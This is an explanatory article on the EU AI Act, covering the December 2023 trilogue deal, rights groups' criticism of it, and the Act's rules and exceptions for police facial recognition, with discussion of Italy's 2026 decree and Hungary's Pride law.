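# The dispute between rights groups and EU negotiators over the AI Act agreed in December 2023

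## The December 2023 deal and the two verdicts on it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and, as a regulation, applies directly in all 27 member states. It covers the companies that develop AI systems for the EU market and the businesses and public authorities, including police forces, that use them.

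Negotiators agreed on the main content of the AI Act late on Friday 8 December 2023. The politicians who had led the talks called it a world first that protects fundamental rights. Four organisations that had campaigned on the law replied that it was full of loopholes and permitted biometric surveillance, the tracking of people by their faces or other bodily features.

### The law and the people who negotiated it

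The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels by the harm they could do. *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023) gives examples of each. Spam filters and AI in video games carry minimal risk, and the law places no requirements on them. Chatbots carry limited risk, and their makers mainly have to tell people they are dealing with a machine. High-risk systems include software that scores school exams, sorts job applications or assesses the reliability of evidence in court. Companies may sell these systems only after meeting requirements that the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* (March 2024) summarises as reducing risks, keeping logs, being accurate and transparent, and ensuring human oversight. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law of 2026, the AI omnibus, postponed them. The highest level consists of the practices prohibited by Article 5, such as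 social scoring by governments. Most of the dispute in December 2023 was about which tools used by police and border authorities belonged in Article 5, and with what exceptions.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend the proposal, and both must approve the same final text. To agree on one, small teams from all three institutions negotiate behind closed doors in a trilogue. Much of what outsiders know about the December 2023 talks comes from Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the Brussels news site Euractiv. *Luca Bertuzzi on the EU AI Act's political deal and what's next*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the process fairly opaque and credits him with making it more visible.

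Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, spoke for the Commission. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's team as co-rapporteurs. Carme Artigas, Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, negotiated for the Council because Spain held its rotating presidency.

Of the four critics, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, led the coalition that lobbied on the Act. Access Now is an international group that defends human rights in digital matters. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit with German and Swiss branches, studies automated decision-making. Amnesty International made the broadest demand, calling for a ban on the development, export and use of facial recognition for identification by anyone, public or private.

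### Positions before the final talks

The Commission's April 2021 proposal already prohibited the police from identifying people in real time in public places by their faces or other bodily features, though with exceptions. In December 2022, the governments in the Council adopted a position that excluded national security, defence and military purposes from the law altogether and changed the provisions on law enforcement, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. Parliament, by contrast, voted in June 2023 to ban live facial recognition in public without any exception.

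The rights groups later judged the deal against that vote, but Parliament's negotiators had moved away from it before the last round began. On 15 November 2023 Benifei told a conference that Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights* reported. About a week later he and his co-rapporteur, Tudorache, circulated a compromise paper on policing. According to Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook's law enforcement section*, they now accepted exceptions for the targeted search for victims of certain serious crimes and for locating suspects of those crimes. They still resisted the broad national security exemption that France wanted.

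Minutes before the final talks opened on 6 December, Benifei spoke openly of the need to allow "some openings" for the Council's exceptions and to pair them with independent supervision, so that the state would not be checking itself, according to Baccini. So by then the co-rapporteurs were bargaining over how wide the exceptions would be and who would control them. It was close to settled that there would be some exceptions, even though the unconditional ban remained Parliament's official position.

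### Thirty-seven hours

All sides were under time pressure. Spain's presidency would end with the year, Parliament faced elections in June 2024, and Hungary was to take over the presidency soon after. According to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023), if negotiators did not reach an agreement in the next few months, the law would probably have to wait at least another year for a new Parliament of unknown composition.

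The negotiators met at about three in the afternoon on Wednesday 6 December and talked for 22 hours. At one point the Council's website mistakenly announced an agreement, and staff quickly removed the notice. The first big subject was foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for them instead of binding rules, partly to spare European start-ups such as Mistral AI. Parliament insisted on binding rules and largely got them. All such models would have transparency duties, and the most powerful would have further duties, such as testing and reporting serious incidents.

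An official who was in the room later told the journalists' collective Investigate Europe that the negotiators turned to the prohibitions, and with them police powers, only at six in the morning, after a night on other subjects. By then the Council had proposed a package that Euractiv, as cited by IAPP, called "extremely close to the Council position". Daniel Leufer, an analyst at Access Now, called the package "an absolute disgrace" and urged Parliament to refuse it. Early on Thursday afternoon, Breton announced a pause until the next day.

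The package split Parliament's side. *The Member States' Wish List*, by Henning, summarises Euractiv's reporting that Tudorache supported the Council's demands, at least for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament. Her party governed Spain and wanted a success for its presidency. Benifei opposed the demands and so disagreed with the head of his own group. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions. This account rests on what participants told one news outlet, so the details call for some caution. But it fits the participants' incentives, and it means that Parliament and the governments were each less united than either the celebrations or the criticism suggested.

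The talks resumed at nine on Friday morning and ended shortly before midnight, bringing the total to about 37 hours (36 in some accounts). Agence Europe, a Brussels news service with no stake in the campaign, judged that Parliament had prevailed on foundation models but headed its account of the Friday session "Victory for the EU Council on security issues". It noted that the list of prohibited practices included numerous exemptions requested by certain governments. Its coverage thus supported the rights groups' view that the governments had gained more from the policing chapter. Parliament did win some points there, including a ban on using people's bodily features to sort them by race, religion or political opinion. Bertuzzi described a strong clash with the governments over that ban when Hendrix (2023) interviewed him the day after the deal for *Europe Advances Its AI Act*.

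### Two sets of leaked documents

Two leaks make it possible to check claims about who wanted what. Henning's article, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, includes the full text of a paper headed "Prohibitions – final deal" that the Council presented during the trilogue. The paper contains proposed wording for Article 5, the law's scope, and the parts of the high-risk list that concern policing, migration and border control. Many clauses have a bracketed status note, such as "draft agreement" or "Council proposal to delete". These notes show what the sides had already accepted and what the governments were still asking for.

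The governments asked for more than they got on several points. For instance, they wanted to let authorities sort people by race, religion or sexual orientation where those traits had a direct link to a specific crime or threat, but the first reports on the compromise indicated that Parliament had blocked this. They wanted to ban emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from a face or voice, only at work and in education, and the negotiators announced exactly that. The paper is good evidence of what the governments wanted midway through the talks, but it doesn't show by itself what the law permits.

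The other leak is larger and covers a longer period. In *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) analysed more than 100 internal documents from meetings of Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, and spoke to several participants in the negotiations. The Council normally presents a single position in a trilogue, but the minutes record the positions of individual governments. In November 2022 France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", and eight other governments, including Italy, Sweden, Finland and Hungary, later backed France's position. On 15 November 2023 the French delegation warned that companies might move to regions where fundamental rights "did not play a role" if the law did not permit wider use of the technologies.

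The article by Maggiore and colleagues is the best source on the governments' positions, because it draws on minutes, which leave less room for hindsight than interviews do. Its claims about what the police may now do are less well supported. It suggests, for example, that police with national security concerns could freely aim AI surveillance at climate protests. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer quoted in the article, rejects that kind of inference. He argues that an exception in the AI Act does not make a practice lawful, because national constitutions and other laws still apply. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, responds in the same article that such protection mostly comes after the violation, and that the people affected often cannot or will not complain. Both points seem right, and they apply to nearly every exemption in the Act.

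### What each side said

Breton posted "Deal!" just before midnight. In a message that Michigan Public (2023) reproduced, he wrote that the EU had become "the very first continent to set clear rules for the use of AI". In the longer *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023), he called the agreement historic and a launchpad for European start-ups. He added, "We do not want any mass surveillance in Europe," and described the bans as well balanced, with a small number of well-defined exemptions.

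The co-rapporteurs gave their verdicts in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the deal. Benifei credited Parliament's resilience for a law that kept "rights and freedoms" at the centre of the technology's development, and said that correct implementation would be key. Tudorache promised "strong safeguards" against abuses of technology by public authorities. His statement is the more surprising of the two, because Euractiv reported that he had for a time supported the governments' package.

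Artigas made the strongest claims when she opened the press conference, saying that the negotiators had settled all outstanding political issues and that the text had "no loopholes" that would undermine fundamental rights. Nobody could have shown this then. Bertuzzi, who had seen working drafts, told Hendrix that the negotiators had no agreed text for some articles and that politically important details could still change. Some did in the weeks that followed. The claim to be first is better supported if its qualifiers are kept. Bertuzzi pointed out that China already had AI rules, but Breton spoke of the first continent and Benifei of the first "horizontal" law, meaning one that covers all sectors.

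The rights groups had no text to work from either, and most of them said so. In EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023), published the day after the deal, policy adviser Sarah Chander conceded "some limited gains for human rights" but called the result "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". EDRi listed both gains and losses and acknowledged that the conditions for live facial recognition were narrower than governments had sought. Chander's colleague Ella Jakubowska wrote that Parliament had fought hard to limit the damage, but that the package on biometric surveillance was lukewarm at best.

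In *AI Act deal*, Müller and Spielkamp gave AlgorithmWatch's verdict, the mildest of the four. They counted as "big wins" a mandatory assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, public transparency about high-risk systems, and a right to an explanation for people affected by a decision. They also noted that the list of bans had grown considerably since the Commission's first draft. But they complained that "major loopholes" weakened these gains. The main ones were that developers have a say in whether their own systems count as high-risk, and that there are exceptions for police, migration and national security.

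Access Now was harsher. Its *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, published on 14 December, disputed both of Artigas's claims and dismissed Breton's claim that the rules on live identification were "a full ban" with three exceptions. It concluded that the Act was "no gold standard" and had been a concession to industry and law enforcement from its earliest days. It blamed Parliament as well as governments, saying that even Parliament had been reluctant to prohibit the most dangerous systems at borders.

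Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International wrote of a "devastating precedent" for the rest of the world. His statement named no gains because Amnesty, after studying facial recognition in New York, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories, had concluded that no safeguard can prevent the harm it does. Anyone who accepts that conclusion has to count every exception as a defeat, however narrow, and has no reason to debate judicial approval or lists of crimes.

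These statements differ largely because each speaker compared the deal with something different. Breton compared it with having no law, the option some companies had urged on him. AlgorithmWatch compared it with the 2021 draft and found improvements, while Amnesty compared it with Parliament's vote of June 2023 and found a retreat. All three comparisons are accurate, but none establishes whether the exceptions are narrow in practice. Business groups, by contrast, complained of heavy compliance burdens, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*.

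### The votes of 2024

The ambassadors of all 27 governments approved the final text on 2 February 2024. France had held out until the last days over the rules for AI models. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that its interior ministry was satisfied with the law enforcement exceptions. Austria put on record its concerns about those exceptions and about remote biometric identification, so at least one government partly shared the rights groups' worries.

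Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. "The EU has delivered," Tudorache said. Access Now called the law "a failure for human rights" on the same occasion, three months after the deal and with the text in hand, though people sometimes attach the phrase to the December agreement. Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024) also states that Parliament entered the last talks with a very strong text and fell "at the final hurdle". That account is too simple for live facial recognition, because the co-rapporteurs had offered exceptions two weeks before those talks began.

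The groups still disagreed with the negotiators after reading the full text. Amnesty International now acknowledged that the first rules of this kind were a milestone, but still held that they failed to incorporate basic human rights principles. AlgorithmWatch had sounded the most hopeful in December. On 3 April, it published *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (Aszódi, 2024), a review of the final law against the whole coalition's demands, and urged lawmakers elsewhere to learn from the EU's "many mistakes". The coalition still planned to work with the law and was drafting a guide to help civil society get as much out of it as possible.

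## Live facial recognition by police

Breton claimed the rule was "a full ban" with three exceptions, and Access Now responded by calling it a "guidebook" for using live facial recognition. Both were describing Article 5(1)(h), which generally forbids live identification by police, and the paragraphs after it, which set out in some detail the conditions under which police may still use it. How strict the ban is depends on how hard those conditions are to meet and on whether a state chooses to allow any exceptions, which no state has to do.

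### What the ban covers

*Article 5* of the Act prohibits the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The European Commission explained how it interprets these terms in its non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* of February 2025. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, summarises them. Under the guidelines, identification means searching for a person in a database, so unlocking a phone with one's face does not count. "Real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot escape the ban by adding an artificial one. A publicly accessible space can be privately owned, but a shop that scans for thieves on its own account falls under the high-risk rules instead of the ban. Under *Recital 33*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, police and border guards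 may still check the identity of someone standing in front of them.

Article 5's ban on live facial recognition by police covers only its use, whereas most of the article's other bans also cover selling a system. Companies may therefore still develop, sell and export live facial recognition, all of which Amnesty had wanted to ban.

The police may use live identification only where it is strictly necessary to:

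- search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
- locate or identify a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

The list in the European Commission's *Annex II* has 16 entries. It includes murder, rape, kidnapping and armed robbery, but also drug trafficking, sabotage, environmental crime and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the others. The four-year threshold applies to the maximum sentence, which may be far longer than the one the suspect is likely to get. The offences have no common European definition. In Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), Alice Giannini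 and Sarah Tas give the example of rape, which not all countries defined by lack of consent at the time. The same conduct could therefore justify a live search in one member state but not in another.

### The conditions for each use

A state must pass a law before its police can rely on any of these exceptions. Under Article 5(5), the national law must name the purposes and offences for which police may use live facial recognition, and set out how they request authorisation and who supervises them. The state must notify the Commission of these rules within 30 days of adopting them. It may allow only some of the purposes, and it may set stricter conditions than the Act does.

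Before using a system, the police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to FPF, the assessment describes the planned use, how long and how often it will happen, which groups it affects, the risks to them, and how the police will supervise the system and reduce those risks. The police must also register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. Giannini and Tas point out that only the Commission and national supervisory authorities can read this section.

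Each use then needs prior authorisation from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. That authority must find, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that the police have limited its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary. Article 5(2) allows a search only to confirm the identity of "the specifically targeted individual". FPF notes an exception to this rule for terrorist threats, where police may not yet know whom they are looking for. Giannini and Tas see a weakness in the word "targeted", because the Act does not define it and a target need not be a formal suspect.

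In urgent cases the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. The guidelines reserve this for situations where getting authorisation beforehand is "effectively and objectively impossible". If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and the results. In urgent cases they may also register the system late, but Article 5 does not allow the same delay for the impact assessment.

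A match alone cannot justify an arrest or any other decision with an adverse legal effect on a person. The guidelines connect this rule with Article 14, which requires two competent people to confirm a match separately. Article 14 is one of the high-risk rules that the AI omnibus postponed, so the two-person check is probably not yet binding under the Act itself. The omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also added two bans on AI-generated sexual material to Article 5 but did not change the conditions for live identification.

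Finally, the police must notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, of each use. Their annual reports to the Commission include how many requests for authorisation succeeded, and the Commission publishes combined figures. Those figures should eventually give a better idea than the Act's wording of how narrow the exceptions are.

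### What Parliament won and lost

The earlier drafts support EDRi's concession that governments had sought wider exceptions. The Council's position of December 2022 covered all 32 offences in the EU's law on arrest warrants where the maximum sentence was at least three years, rather than the four years later agreed. It also let states add other offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years. The negotiators cut the list to 16, removing offences such as fraud, forgery, computer crime and helping people to enter a country illegally.

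The governments had also wanted to use live identification against threats to critical infrastructure, even when people were not in danger. Under Recital 33, a disruption to infrastructure can now justify its use only if it creates an imminent threat to life or physical safety, although the recital extends this to serious harm to basic supplies or to the core function of the state. The 2022 text also set no deadline in hours for requesting authorisation in urgent cases.

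Parliament's June 2023 text would have banned live facial recognition unconditionally, for private operators as well as law enforcement. Parliament gave up that ban and accepted exceptions in return for a shorter list of crimes for which police could use the technology, more conditions on its use and some additional bans.

### A kidnapping suspect at a railway station

Suppose the police believe that a man who kidnapped a child yesterday will pass through a city's main railway station tonight. If their country has no law allowing live searches for suspects, they may not run one, even with a judge's approval. If it has such a law, they check that the law covers kidnapping, which is listed in Annex II, and that the maximum sentence for the crime is at least four years. The impact assessment must be ready, so a force that wants to react quickly will have prepared it long before. The police then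 ask for permission to look for this one man, at this station, for perhaps six hours. They must explain why they expect him there and why officers with a photograph would not be enough.

If the authority agrees, the cameras capture the face of everyone who walks through. The software turns each face into a series of numbers and compares it with the numbers for the suspect's photograph. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) explains that such a system calculates how similar two faces are and does not really recognise anyone. An officer therefore has to look at the match and establish who the man is before arresting him. If the tip arrives ten minutes before the train, the police can switch the system on first and request authorisation afterwards. They could also search for the child's face, and neither the crime list nor the four-year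 threshold applies to that search.

A police request to scan a demonstration to find out who is there would fail because recording attendance is not a permitted purpose, police would not be looking for a specific person, and blocking a road is not one of the listed crimes.

Article 5 does not rule out live facial recognition at demonstrations. If the police had good grounds to expect a kidnapper at a march, a judge could approve a search for him there after weighing the effect on everyone else's rights. The cameras would then scan every marcher. A credible threat of a terrorist attack on the march could also justify a search, possibly without a named target. Sabotage is on the list of crimes that can justify a search, so a climate activist suspected of it could be a lawful target wherever the maximum sentence is high enough. The article therefore protects marchers fairly well against police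 who want a list of names, but much less well against being scanned. The police may also film the march and search the recording later, under looser rules.

### Amnesty's case against any exception

Amnesty International's objection centres on the scan. An authorisation can limit whom the police look for, but the system has to measure every face to find a match. Amnesty holds that such indiscriminate processing can never be necessary and proportionate, whatever the purpose.

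Amnesty International's field research is mostly about which people the cameras film. Volunteers mapped surveillance cameras in New York, and Amnesty found more of them in parts of the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens where more residents were non-white. It estimated that cameras covered more than half the area of two neighbourhoods in Hyderabad. In Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, it documented a system called Red Wolf that scans Palestinians' faces at checkpoints and helps determine whether they may pass.

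This is good evidence that surveillance can fall most heavily on people with little power to object to it. It leaves open whether any safeguard could work, because none of these places had rules like Article 5, with its closed list of crimes and separate authorisation for each search. The work in New York and Hyderabad also measured camera coverage more than the effects of live searches. Amnesty's conclusion therefore rests mainly on its principle.

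The principle still deserves to be taken seriously. According to FPF, the Commission warns in its guidelines that a "feeling of constant surveillance" can deter people from assembling. One six-hour search at one station seems unlikely to create that feeling, but frequent searches across a city could, and Article 5 does not limit how many authorisations the police may obtain.

### The national security exclusion

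The adopted AI Act, including these conditions, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body uses them (Article 2(3)). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that this exclusion also covers practices the Act otherwise prohibits. An authority that scanned a station purely for national security would need no authorisation under Article 5 and would not have to notify anyone under the Act, so the search would be missing from the annual figures.

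The word "exclusively" limits the national security exemption. If the police use the same cameras to look for armed robbers, the Act applies to that search. But the Act does not define national security or require anyone to check in advance whether an authority is invoking it honestly.

Anton Ekker's point that an exception is not a permission also applies here, because other laws still bind the security services. However, the exclusion removes the independent approval and the notifications that Article 5 would have guaranteed, so whether people get equivalent protection depends on each country's security law.

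### Whether the Act legalises or limits the practice

Ella Jakubowska of EDRi wrote that the Act had "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". Taken literally, this is too strong, because the Act does not itself give any police force the power to use the technology, and a state that passes no enabling law keeps the full ban. Giannini and Tas, who are critical of the Act, also conclude that states can benefit from the exceptions only through national law.

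Live facial recognition by police was arguably unlawful in many EU states even before the AI Act, so the usual reply that the Act limits something police could already do is too simple. The Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, already allowed biometric identification only where it was strictly necessary. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, held that a state cannot just copy that clause into national law and treat it as a legal basis. Giannini and Tas reported in December 2024 that many states, including Italy and the Netherlands, had only copied the clause.

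Governments that want to use live facial recognition used to have to design and defend their own schemes. The Act now gives them a model that all the EU institutions have approved. FPF stresses the Act's restrictive effect, saying that its overlapping requirements create "an extremely limited environment" for using live identification. Both effects are visible in Italy, which passed an enabling law in 2026.

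### Italy's decree

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and has been enforceable since August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, FPF reported in an overview in the same series that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions.

In March 2026 the Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital-rights group, wrote that searching recorded video was the only form of remote biometric identification that police in Italy could use. On 24 June the government sent parliament a draft decree (Camera dei Deputati, *Atto del Governo n. 418*, 2026) that would allow live searches, both to prevent threats and within criminal proceedings, as well as searches of recordings. Its stated aim was to adapt Italian law to the AI Act, which is a little misleading, since the Act does not oblige any state to permit live identification. A submission to a parliamentary hearing, published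 by the lower house (Camera dei Deputati, 2026), called biometric identification the most problematic part of the draft.

On 30 July a Commission spokesman described the prohibition on facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces as "a clear ban". Like Breton, he made it sound simpler than it is. *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026), a report on the warning, lists the three circumstances in which the practice is permitted. According to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026), the spokesman also said he did not have all the facts about the Italian decree and was not prejudging it. So he was objecting to tracking people's daily movements in general, and did not accuse Italy of breaking a particular rule. The Italian government answered that it would continue to respect EU law, and a committee of the lower house postponed its vote.

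The Italian cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August. According to Il Post, Article 8 allows live identification in two cases: to prevent a specific and serious threat, such as a terrorist attack, and to find missing people or victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The police may compare faces only with a database built for that purpose, and they must delete it when the authorisation expires. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reported that the basic scheme had survived but that the government had added safeguards after the Commission's warning. The AI Act gave the government an occasion to legislate and then seems to have restrained it somewhat.

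The most contested point is who authorises the police to use the system. Il Post, relying on the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, described a procedure in which a police chief applies to the public prosecutor, who decides how, when and for how long the police may use it. In urgent cases the police can tell the prosecutor orally and start. They then have 24 hours to request authorisation, and the prosecutor has another 24 to decide. In other parts of Italian criminal procedure a judge makes this kind of decision, because the prosecutor represents one side of the case. Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister, said that prosecutors and judges would share the task but did not explain how. Sky TG24 reported a double check by both.

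Article 5 requires authorisation from a judicial authority or an independent administrative one. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, which helps the government's case. But in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Prokuratuur*, an Estonian case, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to phone data. A procedure that left the decision to the prosecutor alone could be challenged on the same ground.

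Italy published the decree, number 160 of 2026, in its official gazette on 15 September, and its rules have applied since 30 September. *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (NT+ Diritto, 2026) reports that live identification needs authorisation from "the judicial authority", which could mean a prosecutor or a judge. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) described the rules as a deployment a day after they took effect. However, the rules created a legal power, which is not evidence that any Italian police force has used it.

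## Facial recognition on recorded footage

Before 2026, Italian police could use facial recognition only on recordings, and Hungary has had a system for comparing still images for about a decade. The AI Act classes such searches as high-risk rather than prohibiting them. The conditions in Article 26(10) are much looser than those for live identification, and also looser than what Parliament announced in December 2023. Several critics accused the governments of rewriting the deal after it was announced.

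### From the announcement to the legal text

Parliament's June 2023 position would have banned searches of recorded footage from public places unless a court authorised them for investigating a serious crime. The governments did not want to require any authorisation. The trilogue paper that Henning published lists these searches as a "high-risk use case only", with a duty to notify two national supervisory authorities when deploying such a system.

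In an interview with Hendrix the day after the deal, Luca Bertuzzi said he expected the rules for live and recorded footage to be similar. If they were very different, he said, the police could avoid all the safeguards for live use by pausing the system for a minute and then watching the footage again.

The European Parliament also announced in its press release that police would use the technology on recordings "strictly" to search for a specific person convicted or suspected of a serious crime. The preceding sentence of the release described the exceptions for biometric identification in general as subject to prior judicial authorisation, so readers could reasonably assume that a court would have to approve searches of recordings too. Henning reported the same limit to serious crime but noted that it was still unclear which crimes would count.

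The full legal text, which the Council had drafted under Spain's presidency by 22 December, no longer limited these searches to serious crime. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had followed the law for her group, protested in Politico that it let police search recordings without court approval, which the December deal had not allowed. She called the text an "attack on civil rights", according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*. In Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024), published on 12 January, she blamed the Spanish presidency for a text that no longer matched the agreement on crucial points. Hahn sat in the same political group as Tudorache, one of the negotiators.

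Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of Parliament, pointed out that the text fell short of Parliament's own press release. In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, he predicted that cities would use facial recognition to drive out homeless people for trespassing, as he said had happened in Como, and that police would use it against graffiti sprayers.

The campaign coalition Reclaim Your Face had counted the limit to serious cross-border crime among the few biometric safeguards to survive the trilogue. In *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, the coalition wrote that governments had "gutted" the limit in technical talks, although Spanish negotiators had promised that nothing substantive would change after 8 December. It named France, which was preparing for the Paris Olympics, as the main force behind the change. The coalition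 based its claim about France on press reports, but the claim is consistent with the French positions recorded in the leaked Coreper minutes.

Neither the Spanish presidency nor the co-rapporteurs seem to have answered these accusations publicly. The closest thing to an official reply came from the Commission, which reminded governments after the ambassadors approved the Act in February 2024 that they could adopt stricter rules on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*. That is true, but the critics had complained that Parliament announced a limit for the whole EU.

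The drafters could argue that they had changed nothing, because the negotiators had left the trilogue without an agreed text on some articles. This defence is weak for the limit on types of crime, which Parliament itself announced and which Henning and the coalition also understood to be part of the deal. The evidence is less clear for court approval, which appeared in the press release only in a general sentence about biometric identification.

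### What Article 26(10) requires

The adopted wording, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, differs from the announcement on every main point:

| | Parliament's announcement | Article 26(10) |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | A serious crime | Any criminal offence |
| Who authorises | A court, on the natural reading | A court, or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review |
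| When | Beforehand | Beforehand, or "without undue delay" and within 48 hours |
| Searches without authorisation | None mentioned | The "initial identification of a potential suspect" from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence |

Breyer's main criticism therefore still applies in full. A petty offence is enough if national law treats it as a crime.

Hahn's criticism is partly right. The police need an authorisation to search for someone they already suspect, but it need not come from a court. An administrative authority that authorises live identification must be independent, but Article 26(10), on recorded footage, does not use that word. The exception for a first identification matters more, because putting a name to an unknown face is probably the most common reason to run facial recognition on a recording, and the Act does not require the police to get anyone's permission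 for it.

Each use must still be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. The rules on a refused authorisation and on decisions based solely on a match are much the same as those for live use. The police must also document each use in the police file and report annually to the national supervisory authorities, though they may leave out sensitive operational details. Governments had tried to avoid these conditions, so Parliament did win some concessions.

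The article also forbids police to use these systems "in an untargeted way, without any link" to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a missing person. Reclaim Your Face objected that a vague link to a threat could be enough to justify a search. This overstates how loose the adopted text is, because the threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, but the threatened offence can be minor. It is also unclear whether the sentence bans an untargeted search that has some link to an offence. Police would still have to show that such a search was strictly necessary, and courts may rely on that test more than on the ban.

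These rules do not bind the police yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Chapter III, Section 3, of the Act, which includes Article 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in service by 2 December 2027 into line, unless a significant change in design makes the duties apply sooner. The legislators justified the delay mainly by the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities, neither of which a judge needs to authorise a search.

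EDRi argued in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* that facial recognition searches of recordings are in effect banned until a state has updated its laws to meet the Act's conditions. It is hard to find this rule in the Act. Article 5 makes live use depend on a new national law, but Article 26(10), which covers recorded footage, has no such clause. The Law Enforcement Directive does require a legal basis in national law, but some states already have one.

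### Graffiti at a demonstration

Suppose someone sprays a slogan on a bank during a march. The next day, the police have a recording that shows the person's face, but they do not know who it is. They could not have used live facial recognition to search for the person during the march, because damage to property is not one of the 16 listed offences.

On Sunday, the police can compare the face in the recording with a police database, assuming that Article 26(10) already applies and that graffiti is a crime in that country. This probably counts as a first identification and needs no authorisation, because the footage of the spraying is an objective fact directly linked to the offence. An officer then has to check the match and look for other evidence, such as paint or a witness. National law may exempt the police from the two-person check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

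Once the police have a name, they may want to trace the suspect through the rest of the recording to see where he went and whom he met. This is a targeted search for a suspect, so they must request authorisation within 48 hours. They would also have to explain why one slogan on a wall justifies running the software over thousands of other marchers, and a court might well find that it does not.

The police may not identify everyone in the recording to make a list of who attended. Identifying the twenty people standing around the sprayer is a harder case. The police could say they are looking for accomplices, which links the search to the offence, and whether the search is allowed would depend on what the authority or a court considers strictly necessary. Breyer raised this possibility when he warned that the text did not rule out facial recognition among demonstrators, as after the 2017 G20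 summit in Hamburg.

### Where live identification ends

Police can therefore face very different rules for comparing the same face from the same camera, depending on when they run the comparison. Recital 32 gives two reasons for treating live use more strictly. Live use leaves little time to check or correct a mistake before officers act on it, whereas a search of recordings allows more. Live use can also deter people from assembling, but so can a search of recordings, because someone who expects a fine two weeks after a march has nearly as much reason to stay at home as someone who expects the police to stop him there.

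The ban on live use also covers short delays, so it is hard to say when a delay is long enough to escape it. Under Article 3(42) the delay must be "significant", and Recital 17 counts "near-live" material as live. In its 2025 guidelines, quoted in EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the prohibition*, the Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment but says a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them.

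This test depends on how people move, so it sets no fixed number of minutes. Bertuzzi's one-minute pause would not exempt the police from the ban at a rally where the crowd stands in a square for two hours. Travellers pass through a ticket barrier within seconds, so the police could argue that even a short delay there was significant, though the rule against artificial delays would weaken their case. A march is even harder to judge, because a marcher leaves each street corner quickly but stays on the march all afternoon, and the answer depends on whether the "place" is the corner or the whole march.

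### Hungary's law on Pride marches

This question arose in practice in Hungary. On 18 March 2025 its parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, adopted amendments within 24 hours and without public debate. The amendments banned assemblies that "promote" homosexuality, including Budapest Pride, and made attending one an infraction, an offence less serious than a crime, with fines of up to 200,000 forint (about €500). They also allowed facial recognition in all infraction proceedings. Previously the police could use it only for infractions punishable by detention.

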